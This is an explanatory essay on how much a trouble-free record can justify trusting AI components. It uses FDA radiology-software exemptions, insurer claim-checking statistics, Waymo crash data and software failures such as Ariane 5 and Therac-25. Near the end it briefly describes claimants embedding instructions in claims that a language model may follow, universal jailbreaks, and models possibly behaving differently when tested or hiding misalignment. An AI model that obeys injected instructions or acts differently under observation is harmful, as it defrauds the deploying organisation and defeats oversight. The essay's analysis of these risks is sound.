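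Accuracy can also change with a new version or a new product. The Radiological Society of North America, or RSNA (2026), points out that a model trained on mammograms may not do as well on lung nodules or in following up brain cancer. The patients differ, and X-ray, CT and MRI scanners rely on different physics and produce different image flaws. Even within one field, a model that worked in one hospital can do much worse in another.

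| What changes | What the old record still supports | What someone has to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Permission: the program clears scans alone | Its accuracy on these patients | The harm from errors that nobody catches |
| Patients: healthy workers | That it can recognize a collapsed lung | The share of false alarms, and how staff react |
| Version: 4 instead of 3 | That the hospital has a use for it | Accuracy, including on each kind of scanner and patient |
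| Product: lung nodules, same maker | The maker's general competence | Nearly everything about the product |

A usable statement of trust for this hospital would be "Version 3 may sort emergency chest X-rays here, as long as a radiologist reads every scan." Anyone can later check whether the hospital is still doing this.

Trusting so narrowly takes a lot of work, because strictly speaking every update has to be evaluated from scratch. It can also be unsafe. RSNA complains that the FDA often requires makers to leave a cleared model "locked", which can prevent updates that would keep it accurate as scanners and patients change. So regulators need a way to decide when evidence about existing products is enough to trust the next one.

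### The FDA's four factors

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration and good manufacturing practice. Class III devices, which include many that keep patients alive, need full approval before sale. For most class II devices, the maker files a premarket notification, known as a 510(k) after a section of the law, and can't sell the device until the FDA finds it "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market.

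The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved programs that point out suspicious areas on mammograms, breast ultrasounds, and X-rays of lungs and teeth from class III to class II. Their makers still had to file a 510(k).

The FDA can also exempt a class II device type from the 510(k) altogether, if it finds that the review is not necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. It exempted 62 types in January 1998, and the FDA's *Procedures for Class II Device Exemptions from Premarket Notification* (1998) set out the factors it had considered:

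1. The device has no significant history of false or misleading claims, or of risks that come from its own design or materials.
2. The characteristics that make it safe and effective are well established.
3. Users can readily detect a harmful change in the device before it hurts anyone, or the change would not materially increase the risk of injury, wrong diagnosis or ineffective treatment.
4. Changes to the device are unlikely to move it into a different class.

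The device's history is the factor most like a clean record, and it has the same weaknesses. In *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026), the National Center for Health Research, a think tank, objects that reporting is so patchy that people often can't know whether a device has a significant history of problems. It adds that a good history for one company's device does not mean the next company's device will be as good.

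Whether the important characteristics are well established depends on how well engineers understand the device. They can say what makes a pair of surgical scissors work, and a buyer can check the steel and the edge. Nobody can yet say which characteristics make a neural network read scans accurately, so its maker has to test it on scans from many patients and see how often it is right. The requirement that changes should not alter the device's class guards against capability drift by excluding devices that a maker could easily turn into something riskier.

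Whether users can detect a harmful change matters most, because the FDA no longer examines new products of an exempt type before they reach patients, so someone else has to notice a bad one. The FDA's example is a chemical reagent that a laboratory uses in blood tests. The laboratory regularly runs samples whose answers it already knows, and if a known positive comes back negative, it can stop using the reagent before any patient gets a false result. The price sticker protected shoppers in the same way.

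A radiologist usually has no known answer to check the program against. If the program marks a spot on a mammogram as suspicious, the doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether it was right, and if both miss a tumor, it may go undetected for years. A hospital could run old scans with confirmed diagnoses through each new version, which would catch a bad update much as the laboratory catches a bad reagent. But if the program starts failing because the hospital has bought a new scanner, this check will miss the problem, because the program will still read the old scans correctly.

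The same question applies outside medicine. If an AI component writes code and an automatic test runs before anything takes effect, users will catch many faults in time. If the component pays invoices, users may learn about a wrong bank account only when the supplier complains, after the money has gone.

The FDA also limits its exemptions. The maker of an exempt device must still file a 510(k) if the device has a new intended use, such as home use by patients instead of professionals, or works on a different basic principle, such as cutting with a laser instead of a blade. These limits are review triggers, which both the NIH and Parliament failed to include when they ended their special rules. Exempt devices remain subject to other rules, including those on manufacturing, and the FDA relies on these rules when it grants an exemption.

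### The attempt to exempt 84 device types

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA temporarily relaxed its review of many devices to increase supplies. On January 15, 2021, five days before the first Trump administration left office, the FDA's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), proposed to make some of these changes permanent. HHS's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* would have exempted 83 class II device types and one unclassified type from 510(k) review. AuntMinnie's *FDA proposal to relax 510(k) rules on AI raises eyebrows* reported that these types included software that detects lung nodules, diagnoses suspicious lesions, finds fractures and sorts urgent scans.

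HHS argued that reviews are expensive and keep new competitors out. It cited a 2010 survey in which companies put the average cost of bringing a 510(k) device to market at $31 million, including $24 million for FDA-related work. HHS admitted that the respondents were probably working on unusually innovative products. It also cited a much lower estimate of $100,000 to prepare and file one notification. AuntMinnie reports that HHS estimated total savings of $9.1 million to $364 million if one new product entered the market in each device type. That range fits savings of $100,000 to $4 million for each of 91 types (the 84, plus seven simpler ones that HHS exempted at once). HHS had only a rough idea of the cost, but even the low figure could deter a small company with a simple product.

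To show that the reviews weren't needed, HHS searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of deaths, injuries and malfunctions, for reports on 184 device types that normally required a 510(k). Over ten years, 110 of them had fewer than 100 reports, and 35 of those had none. HHS relied on these counts even though it acknowledged that the database misses many events and can't show how often they happen.

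The new administration withdrew the proposal on April 16, 2021, after comments from the public and objections from the FDA's device staff. A notice with the same heading, the FDA's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID–19 Public Health Emergency* (2021), gives the reasons. HHS had considered none of the four factors and had ignored product recalls. For 50 of the device types, it had counted only deaths. One of these types had no reported deaths but 73 other reports, including 52 injuries. The list also included a home ventilator and had so many wrong product codes that readers sometimes couldn't tell which device HHS meant. The FDA found no evidence that HHS had consulted or even informed it beforehand.

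Several of the FDA's objections apply to almost any argument that a technology is safe because few people have complained about it. People underreport harm, and a device may have few reports because few people use it. Hugh Harvey, a British consultant on medical AI, made this second point about the radiology software at the time, saying that most of it was only just reaching the market. People also seldom recognize a wrong answer as a device malfunction. If a heart monitor gives an inaccurate reading and a surgeon makes a bad decision because of it, the monitor may never appear in the database.

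Nearly all the devices that HHS counted had also been reviewed by the FDA before sale. Their record therefore couldn't show how unreviewed devices would do, just as the default rates of the 1990s couldn't show what would happen once loan officers stopped interviewing borrowers. HHS hoped to use the pandemic to compare periods with and without review. The idea was sensible, but HHS had less than a year of data, and many of the pandemic policies only let makers modify devices that the FDA had already cleared.

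Many of the comments from device companies criticized the proposal, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. The Digital Therapeutics Alliance, a trade group, complained that HHS would remove the review without putting any other control in its place. Established companies had an interest in objecting, since reviews can keep competitors out, as HHS had warned, but the alliance was right that the proposal included no replacement control.

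### Harrison.ai asks for trust in makers

The 2021 withdrawal was easy to see as political because the administration had changed. In October 2025, with Donald Trump president again, the Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA for a more careful version of the exemption. The petition covered four types of radiology software, which between them point out suspicious areas, assess how likely those areas are to be disease, and move urgent scans up the queue.

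Carey reports in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that, under the proposal, a company with one clearance for software that detects or diagnoses disease could launch any later product of either kind without a 510(k). To launch queue-sorting software this way, it would need an earlier clearance for queue-sorting. In return, companies would monitor their products in use and sell them only to sites that trained their staff. The ordinary rules on quality, complaints and recalls would still apply, as Harrison.ai stressed in its press release, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*.

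Harrison.ai's main argument was about delay. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* contrasts doctors in Sydney or London, whose software can check a chest X-ray for hundreds of findings in under 90 seconds, with doctors in Chicago or Houston who work without it. Makers often bring only a small part of a product to the United States because each use needs its own evidence. The company puts AI's share of American diagnostic radiology work at about 1 percent and cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033.

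The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) process in 2025, so it was hardly blocking the technology. But the complaint could still be right, because a company that has to split one broad product into several narrow ones adds to the number of clearances.

Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* describes comments for and against the petition. Two other makers, Lunit and Quibim, supported it. Lunit argued that when a maker is experienced, repeating the process for every small update or new type of lesion brings "diminishing returns for safety." RSNA, a patients' group and the Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organizations, opposed the petition. RevealDx, a maker with a recent clearance, also opposed it, saying that nobody had yet established how well monitoring after sale works for these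 products. RevealDx's opposition carries some weight because the exemption could well have benefited the company.

The American College of Radiology (2026) neither supported nor opposed the petition outright, but said that hospitals would have to do more of the testing themselves, which nobody pays them to do. Large hospitals might manage, but small practices would have to rely on the maker's claims. The FDA would also stop releasing public summaries for exempt products, and the summaries it releases with each clearance are now the main source of information about these products. The college wanted any exemption to require a public summary and participation in an independent national registry that compares results across hospitals. It runs such a registry, so it had something to gain, but independent monitoring would have fixed a weakness in the plan.

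### The refusal

The FDA refused the petition in a 16-page letter on April 1, 2026. By law, a petition is granted if the agency doesn't respond within 180 days, as the FDA (2025) noted when it asked for comments. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* gives the filing date as October 22, so the review would have ended by default if the FDA hadn't responded by about April 20.

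The FDA's central objection in the letter was that a clearance is a judgment about one device. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes the agency as writing, "Holding a 510(k) clearance may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient." The company might not even have experience with the methods used to develop the cleared device, let alone those its next one will need. A program that points out suspicious areas requires different tests from one that scores how dangerous they look. A new use may also require different experts, patient data and ways of establishing the right answer.

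Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists would readily detect harmful changes by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA replied that doctors often don't know the patient's true condition before acting on the software's output. After a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often needs a biopsy to be sure whether the program has found a cancer or raised a false alarm. By then the patient has already had an invasive procedure, so detecting an error this way comes too late to satisfy the FDA's factor.

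The FDA also objected that each maker would assess its own product's risk and decide what monitoring was enough, and the agency would have no way to evaluate the plan. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that the agency also argued that it could not lawfully grant the exemption.

According to the letter, the FDA had at some point put on hold every notification it cleared under one product code over several years, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of the makers already had an earlier clearance. The FDA concluded that past success doesn't guarantee sound evidence next time. Harrison.ai thinks that if even experienced makers always fall short, the standard itself should be reexamined.

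Both could be partly right. All of these products were eventually cleared, so a hold doesn't prove that the software was dangerous. The extra work may have exposed real faults, or it may only have produced more paperwork. It would help to know how often a product's accuracy or approved uses changed between filing and clearance. Harrison.ai has suggested that the FDA track how often makers drop findings or narrow a product's use in response to the agency's comments, which would partly answer this. But the company was asking the FDA to assume that one clearance predicts good work on the next product, and the holds don't support that assumption.

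How much the delay harms patients depends on whether the software helps them. The National Center for Health Research cites a large study which found that an older generation of software for reading mammograms did not improve cancer detection, though clinics had adopted it widely. This finding is a good reason to ask for evidence of benefit, but a weak reason to doubt today's much more capable programs, since a bad result for one product carries over to another no better than a good result does.

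On balance, the FDA was right to refuse. The petition would have let a company with a cleared program for finding lung nodules launch one for diagnosing breast cancer, based on evidence mostly about the company. A narrower request would have been harder to refuse. For example, a maker might ask to add one closely related finding to a program, keeping the same scan and users, and report its results to an independent registry. The FDA suggested that makers use change plans approved in advance, but Harrison.ai says these don't solve the problem of proving that a broad product works.

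The FDA was still proposing to exempt other devices. Six days after the refusal, the device makers' trade group AdvaMed (2026) wrote to support the agency's new list of class II types proposed for exemption. AdvaMed argued that well-chosen exemptions let both the agency and companies concentrate on riskier technology. That argument is sound for devices whose faults users can see in time.

### Exemption by age in Europe

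The FDA asks what would happen if an exempt device went wrong. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act instead treat long use as one sign that a method such as logistic regression falls outside the Act.

The Commission can defend this exclusion. Legislators wanted to separate AI from simpler traditional software, and without such a line the Act might cover any spreadsheet that fits a curve to past data. The Commission accepts that logistic regression infers a pattern from data, but statisticians have known for decades how it can fail, and anyone can read its weights. The exclusion may also encourage companies to choose a readable formula over an opaque neural network where both work equally well.

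The weakness is that a method can be old while the model that uses it is new. A benefits office could fit a logistic regression to last year's cases and start using it next week to decide whose claims to investigate. That model would have no track record, even though the method has been used for decades. Credit scoring was also long established, but subprime default models failed because lenders had changed how they chose borrowers, a change that readable weights would not have revealed.

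The FDA's question about detection shows the problem more clearly. If the benefits office's model wrongly marks an honest person as suspicious, that person may never learn that a formula was involved. The office sees only the cases it chose to investigate, so it also won't find out how many real frauds it missed. Years of use don't make either kind of error easier to detect.

The exclusion can also lead to very different rules for two systems that do the same job. The AI Act classes the assessment of people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a lender that uses a neural network would have to meet the Act's duties on testing and human oversight, while one that uses logistic regression on the same applicants, with the same error rate, might not. A lender that relies on the guidelines also risks the EU's Court of Justice disagreeing with them.

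Another of the Act's exemptions is closer to the FDA's approach because it depends on what the system does. Article 6 lets a provider treat a system in a high-risk area as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider, which has the most to gain from the exemption, makes this judgment itself. It has to document the judgment, and it can't use the exemption for a system that profiles people.

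Article 111 makes a system's obligations depend partly on its age. High-risk systems already on the market when the Act's duties begin will generally stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Because legislators have postponed the start of those duties, companies have more time to market systems that qualify for the exemption. A significant design change is a reasonable trigger for review, but it would miss a hospital's decision to let an unchanged program clear scans on its own.

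## How much trouble-free use is enough

Once an organization has written down which version of an AI component it wants to trust, and for what, it has to decide how long the component must run without trouble before the checks can stop. The answer depends on how much harm a failure would do and how much effort a check takes, so it is easiest to work out when both can be measured in money.

Suppose an insurer uses an AI component to approve claims, and a person reviews every approval before the money goes out. Each review costs $2 in staff time. Occasionally the component approves a claim it should have turned down, which costs the insurer $50,000 on average. Bad claims look much like good ones, so the reviewers catch only 40 percent of these failures.

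### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth its cost as long as

failure rate × loss × share of failures caught > cost of checking

The break-even failure rate is therefore

$2 ÷ ($50,000 × 0.40) = 1 in 10,000

The insurer saves money by checking if the component fails more often than that. At one failure in 50,000 claims, each $2 check prevents an average of only 40 cents in losses, so the insurer would do better to stop checking. Because the formula compares the existing check only with no check, an insurer relying on it can miss a better option. Reviewers who caught 80 percent of failures for the same $2 per claim would be worth paying until the failure rate fell to 1 in 20,000.

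Under the formula, a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $50,000 is equivalent to a certain loss of $5. That is reasonable for an insurer with thousands of claims, because the losses average out, but not when a single failure could bankrupt the company. If one failure could cost $500 million, the break-even rate would be 1 in 100 million. Nobody could measure the component's failure rate that precisely, so the decision would depend on a guess.

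Some harm is irreversible. An insurer that stops checking too early can lose $50,000, notice, and start checking again, but a hospital that starts checking again can't bring back a patient who has died. The formula also includes only the losses that someone enters. If an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the customer may lose their home while the insurer loses no money. For harms like these, it makes more sense to limit the damage any single failure can cause, as aviation regulators do.

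### From 30,000 clean claims to 150,000

The insurer doesn't know the component's failure rate and has only a clean record, meaning a period in which it observed no serious failure. If the component fails with probability p on each claim, independently of the others, the chance of n claims without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A component that fails on average once in 10,000 claims has a 37 percent chance of getting through 10,000 without a failure, so a clean record of that length is only weak evidence that its failure rate is any lower.

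To find a more convincing length, set the chance of a clean record at 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

After n uses without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the insurer needs 30,000 clean claims. A component at or above the break-even rate would have at most a 5 percent chance of producing such a record, which is different from saying there is a 95 percent chance that the component is good enough.

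The test can also reject good components. One that fails only once in 100,000 claims, ten times better than necessary, still has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 30,000. An insurer that started again from zero after every failure could go on paying for useless checks for years. With one failure the upper bound is about 4.7/n, so the insurer could instead extend the trial to 47,000 claims. (Allowing this second chance makes the overall confidence slightly lower than 95 percent.)

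So far the calculation assumes that the insurer sees every failure. In fact its reviewers catch 40 percent, and the rest of the money goes out without anyone noticing. The record can therefore put a limit only on the visible failure rate, which is 0.4 × p, and the insurer needs

3 ÷ (0.4 × 1/10,000) = 75,000 claims

A count of complaints has the same weakness, except that we don't know what share of problems gets reported. This is why the low counts of device reports that American officials cited in 2021 proved so little.

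The 75,000 is also three times the loss from one failure, divided by the cost of one check. The share of failures caught cancels out, because a weaker check provides less evidence about the failure rate but is also worth less. So the insurer can stop once it has spent three times the cost of one failure on checks, here $150,000, without catching anything. But that shows only that the check isn't worth its price. If the reviewers were catching only 1 percent of failures, the same record would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 in 250. Before the insurer concludes anything about the component, it should measure what share of failures its reviewers catch, for instance by slipping in claims it knows to be bad.

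Claims can also fail together. Suppose that the claims come from corporate clients, about 50 from each, and every client has its own policy wording. A component that misreads one policy may get several of that client's claims wrong. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, which is 0 if the claims are independent and 1 if a client's claims all succeed or all fail. Even a correlation of 0.02 matters. The usual correction multiplies the number of claims by

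1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.98

which brings the total to about 150,000, from 3,000 clients. With a correlation of 1 it would be 3.75 million. The insurer can't estimate the correlation from a clean record, since it has no failures to compare, and would have to use the component's smaller mistakes or experience with similar systems.

An insurer with 1,000 claims a day would collect 150,000 claims in about seven months and spend $300,000 on checks. One with 100 a day would need six years, and would probably have replaced the component several times by then. A small company therefore has to combine its records with those of others using the same version in the same way, or find other evidence.

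### What testing can't show

No organization is large enough to verify much stricter targets through trouble-free use. The software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained why in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). By the rule of three, showing that software meets the airliner limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. A thousand machines would still need 340 years, and the tests would have to closely resemble real flights. Engineers also can't calculate software's failure rate from the failure rates of parts, as they did for the Trident, because software fails through design mistakes, which every copy shares.

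Littlewood and Strigini also considered a Bayesian approach, which starts with a prior, a judgment of how likely each possible failure rate is before testing, and updates it as results come in. The prior can include other evidence, such as how carefully engineers built the software. But someone who starts with no firm view and then sees a year without failures should give only about even odds to a second year without any. To be confident after a year's testing that the software would fail only once in a billion hours, a person must have been nearly confident of it beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini found no other kind of evidence strong enough to justify such a prior, so nobody could show that the software was that reliable, even if it was.

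For modest targets like the insurer's, Bayesian reasoning is more useful, and it suggests that 75,000 claims may be too many. An insurer that wants the lowest average cost should compare the break-even rate with the average of the failure rates that are still plausible, rather than with a 95 percent upper bound. If it starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, that average falls to 1 in 10,000 after 25,000 claims with nothing caught, or after about 50,000 with the correction for clients. Insisting on 95 percent confidence makes the checking last three times as long, which is hard to justify for ordinary losses of money when the insurer can easily bring the checks back.

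A more specific prior can shorten the wait further, but it is easy to misuse. Suppose the insurer believes the component fails once in 100,000 claims or, if it has a certain fault, once in 2,000, and considers the two equally likely. After 20,000 claims with nothing caught, the probability of the fault is only 2 percent. But the insurer got there so quickly by assuming that a rate such as 1 in 8,000 is impossible. A component with that rate would have had a 37 percent chance of producing the same record.

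### 271 million driverless miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the rule of three to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million, or about 275 million miles without a death, to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

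Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports covering almost exactly that distance, 271.3 million miles, without a human driver through June 2026. But its cars have been in fatal crashes, so the calculation for a clean record doesn't apply. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, counted two by January, when the total was about 127 million miles, and noted that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. In August a man died in Dallas after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

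Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that by the January figures Waymo had a higher death rate than human drivers, who drive about 80 million miles per death. That comparison is unfair to Waymo. The national total counts the deaths in a crash once, however many human drivers were involved, while Raifman's method attributes any fatal crash involving a Waymo car entirely to Waymo. One of Waymo's two fatal crashes involved seven cars. Two crashes are also far too few to establish a rate, since they are consistent with anything from one fatal crash per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw conclusions about deaths alone, and Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, thinks that will take about 2 billion miles.

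Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can detect a difference in injury rates sooner. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group, published an independent comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), based on Waymo's mileage and the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government.

| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
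| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Comparison group | Human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways and weighted towards the places Waymo drives most | Human drivers in the same four cities and years, over 222 billion miles |
| Crashes with any injury | 82 percent fewer | 81 percent fewer |
| Other main result | 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or death | 68 percent fewer crashes that a person would normally report to the police |

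Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. Even if that benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the difference would be large. The results vary by city. IIHS found 76 percent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where it had little data.

Critics have objected to these comparisons. Henry Liu, who directs a transportation research center at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that Waymo had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo's benchmark therefore leaves out freeways. This makes the comparison fairer, but it provides almost no evidence about freeway driving. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can outperform it without being safer than a sober, attentive driver.

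Koopman pointed out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with nobody in the car, and an empty car has no passengers to hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) measured the effect using federal crash reports from several companies. Of the driverless crashes Jang compared, 28 percent caused an injury, against 66 percent of crashes with human drivers. The figure was 44 percent for driverless crashes with someone aboard, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. This bias affects how often a crash injures someone, not how often cars crash. Waymo replies that crashes in which any airbag inflates have also fallen by 82 percent, and that its cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

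Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, objects that remote staff help the cars in difficult situations and that outsiders don't know how much. Waymo cites an outside audit that found its remote assistance followed good practice. The crash record still reflects both the cars and the staff, so a company that cut back on remote staff couldn't assume its record would stay as good.

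The mileage also covers many versions of the software. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo pools its versions because less can be learned from smaller samples, and relies on testing before release to show that each new one is safe. Resetting would mean never reaching a conclusion about deaths, but it is quite practical for injuries. Waymo drives 10 million miles in a few weeks. Over that distance, it would have about seven injury crashes at its usual rate and about 38 at the human rate, so an update that made the cars as dangerous as the average driver would soon be obvious.

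A single software fault can affect every car at once. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes a recall in June after several Waymo cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. Waymo had also issued a software fix in late 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, began examining in November 2026 whether the fix had worked, because most reported incidents came after it. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so crash rates alone would not have revealed this fault.

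Outsiders can't do these calculations for companies other than Waymo. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that only Waymo shares its mileage and that federal rules don't require any company to. IIHS wants NHTSA to make every company disclose its mileage.

Some critics reject the whole approach, and *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes their argument that a drug company can't escape the rules for trials by saying that patients would have died of cancer anyway. This is a good reason to demand evidence before cars go out without drivers, but a weaker reason to keep Waymo off the streets where it already operates, because there is now strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people there than human drivers do.

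### Proven in use

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, lets a manufacturer argue that a component is "proven in use" if its operating history shows that dangerous design faults are sufficiently unlikely. The history must cover the same configuration of the component, used in the same or very similar conditions, and the manufacturer must have a reliable way of learning about failures.

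The standard's numbers come from the rule of three. For the strictest safety level in continuous operation, it requires 3 billion hours without a failure, at 95 percent confidence. ISO 26262, the equivalent for cars, requires 1.2 billion hours at its highest level, because it requires only 70 percent confidence, which reduces the multiplier from 3 to 1.2. A part fitted in a million cars that each run for an hour a day would reach that total in a little over three years. Mass production can therefore supply the hours, but keeping the conditions the same is usually harder.

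The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up within a minute of its launch on June 4, 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. One routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that can't hold values above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed below that limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit roughly 30 seconds after liftoff. The conversion failed and the guidance unit shut down. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated an error report as flight data and swung the engines as far as they would go.

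The official inquiry found that the routine did nothing useful on Ariane 5 after liftoff. Engineers had apparently kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked. They had never tested the guidance system with Ariane 5's own flight path, which would have revealed the fault on the ground. More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have helped, since none would have produced a number large enough to trigger the fault. An insurer could make the same mistake by letting its component approve factory claims because it had handled 150,000 household claims without trouble.

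The Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and three of them died of their injuries. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The manufacturer had reused software from earlier models, including the Therac-20, which also had separate hardware that blocked the beam if the settings were dangerous. The manufacturer left most of this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead. Its safety analysis excluded programming errors, partly because the software had already been tested and used. The analysis also put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

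After the accidents, a user of the Therac-20 discovered that one of the fatal bugs was in that machine too. There it had only blown fuses, because the hardware stopped the beam, and nobody had realized that a software fault was the cause. The software's good record had depended on a safeguard that the new machine lacked. The insurer may have such a safeguard without knowing it. If its payment system automatically rejects duplicate claims, for example, the component may have been approving duplicates without this ever appearing in the reviewers' records. Before relying on a clean record, the insurer should list every other safeguard that could have stopped a bad payment and check how often each one did.

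## Whether a clean record means as much for AI components

If a component has handled 150,000 of an insurer's claims without trouble, that record is evidence about next year's claims only if the new claims resemble the old ones and the component handles them the same way. Every argument from a track record depends on this assumption. The assumption is safe for a barcode scanner, which reads the same kind of code millions of times. AI developers rely on it too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment, a tendency to act against what developers and users intend, is very unlikely in newer ones. It also acknowledges that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

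Treating a clean record as evidence of future reliability assumes that nobody is choosing inputs to make the component fail, that past inputs cover the range of future ones, that failures in different places don't coincide, and that the component behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. These assumptions are all less certain for AI than for scanners, though for some AI components they are nearly as certain.

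### Inputs that someone chooses

The rule of three treats each claim as a random draw, but a fraudster's claim isn't random. Suppose a gang discovers that describing a water leak with a certain phrase gets a fraudulent claim approved. It will use the phrase again, and 200 such claims at $50,000 each would cost the insurer $10 million. The clean record was accurate about honest customers but contained no information about the gang, which hadn't started yet.

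People could trick older technologies too, for example by swapping two price stickers in a shop. Language models are more exposed because they receive both instructions and information as text. Someone filing a claim can include an instruction to the model in it, and the model may follow it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, employs people to attack models. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system they tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass. The time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. That is real progress, but the insurer has to compare the attacker's effort with the reward. Even a month of skilled work is worthwhile for an attacker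 if it produces a phrase worth $50,000 each time someone uses it.

Where nobody gains from a failure, attackers matter much less. Hardly anyone has a reason to make a program miss a collapsed lung.

### Humanity's First Exam

A claim can describe any accident in any words, so a record covers only a small part of the possible claims. The insurer has to hope that a component that got one claim right will also get similar ones right.

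In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), all at Google, tested this hope on 18 models. They wrote questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped each question with three variants that changed names, order or layout but not the difficulty. The final set had 136 groups of four, or 544 questions, and each model answered every question six times without tools.

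On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. A stricter test measured how often a model would get all 16 answers right when it tried each of the four questions in a family four times. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent on this test. The weakest of the 18 models was right 69 percent of the time on a single try but scored 19 percent on the stricter test.

If errors fell at random, a model with 97 percent accuracy would get 16 answers right in a row with a probability of

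0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

The best models did much better than 61 percent because a model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter score came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right.

The insurer can't tell from an average accuracy whether the errors are random or consistent. If they are random, the insurer can run each claim several times and take the majority answer. If they are consistent, repeated runs will give the same wrong answer, and customers with that kind of claim will lose every time. Averages can also make two products look closer than they are. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on the stricter score.

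The differences between variants of a question are the most worrying result for anyone who relies on a track record. When one of the 12 best models made any mistake in a family of four variants, it usually did so on only one of them. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. Only 11 of the 324 answers to the other three variants were wrong. A record built on those three would have given little warning of the failures on the fourth.

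These scores overstate how often models fail in ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one slightly older model had already got wrong. People working alone also made mistakes, answering 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly even though the researchers had dropped those that people found hard. But people did worst on arithmetic and logic and best on pictures, while the models did the reverse, and misread images accounted for 73 percent of the models' wrong answers. The insurer should therefore be slower to stop human review of claims that depend on photographs than of claims that depend on arithmetic.

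### One model behind many products

Hundreds of products can run on the same model, so once one customer reports a fault, the developer can fix it for everyone. But a weakness in the model can also affect every product at the same time. If 100 insurers using the model each have 1,500 clean claims, their pooled record is decent evidence about the average failure rate but poor evidence about the chance that all 100 will have many failures in the same month.

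When one model is adapted to different jobs, the adapted versions' failures are only partly independent. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that the performance of models adapted from the same base was correlated, particularly when they had been trained on similar data.

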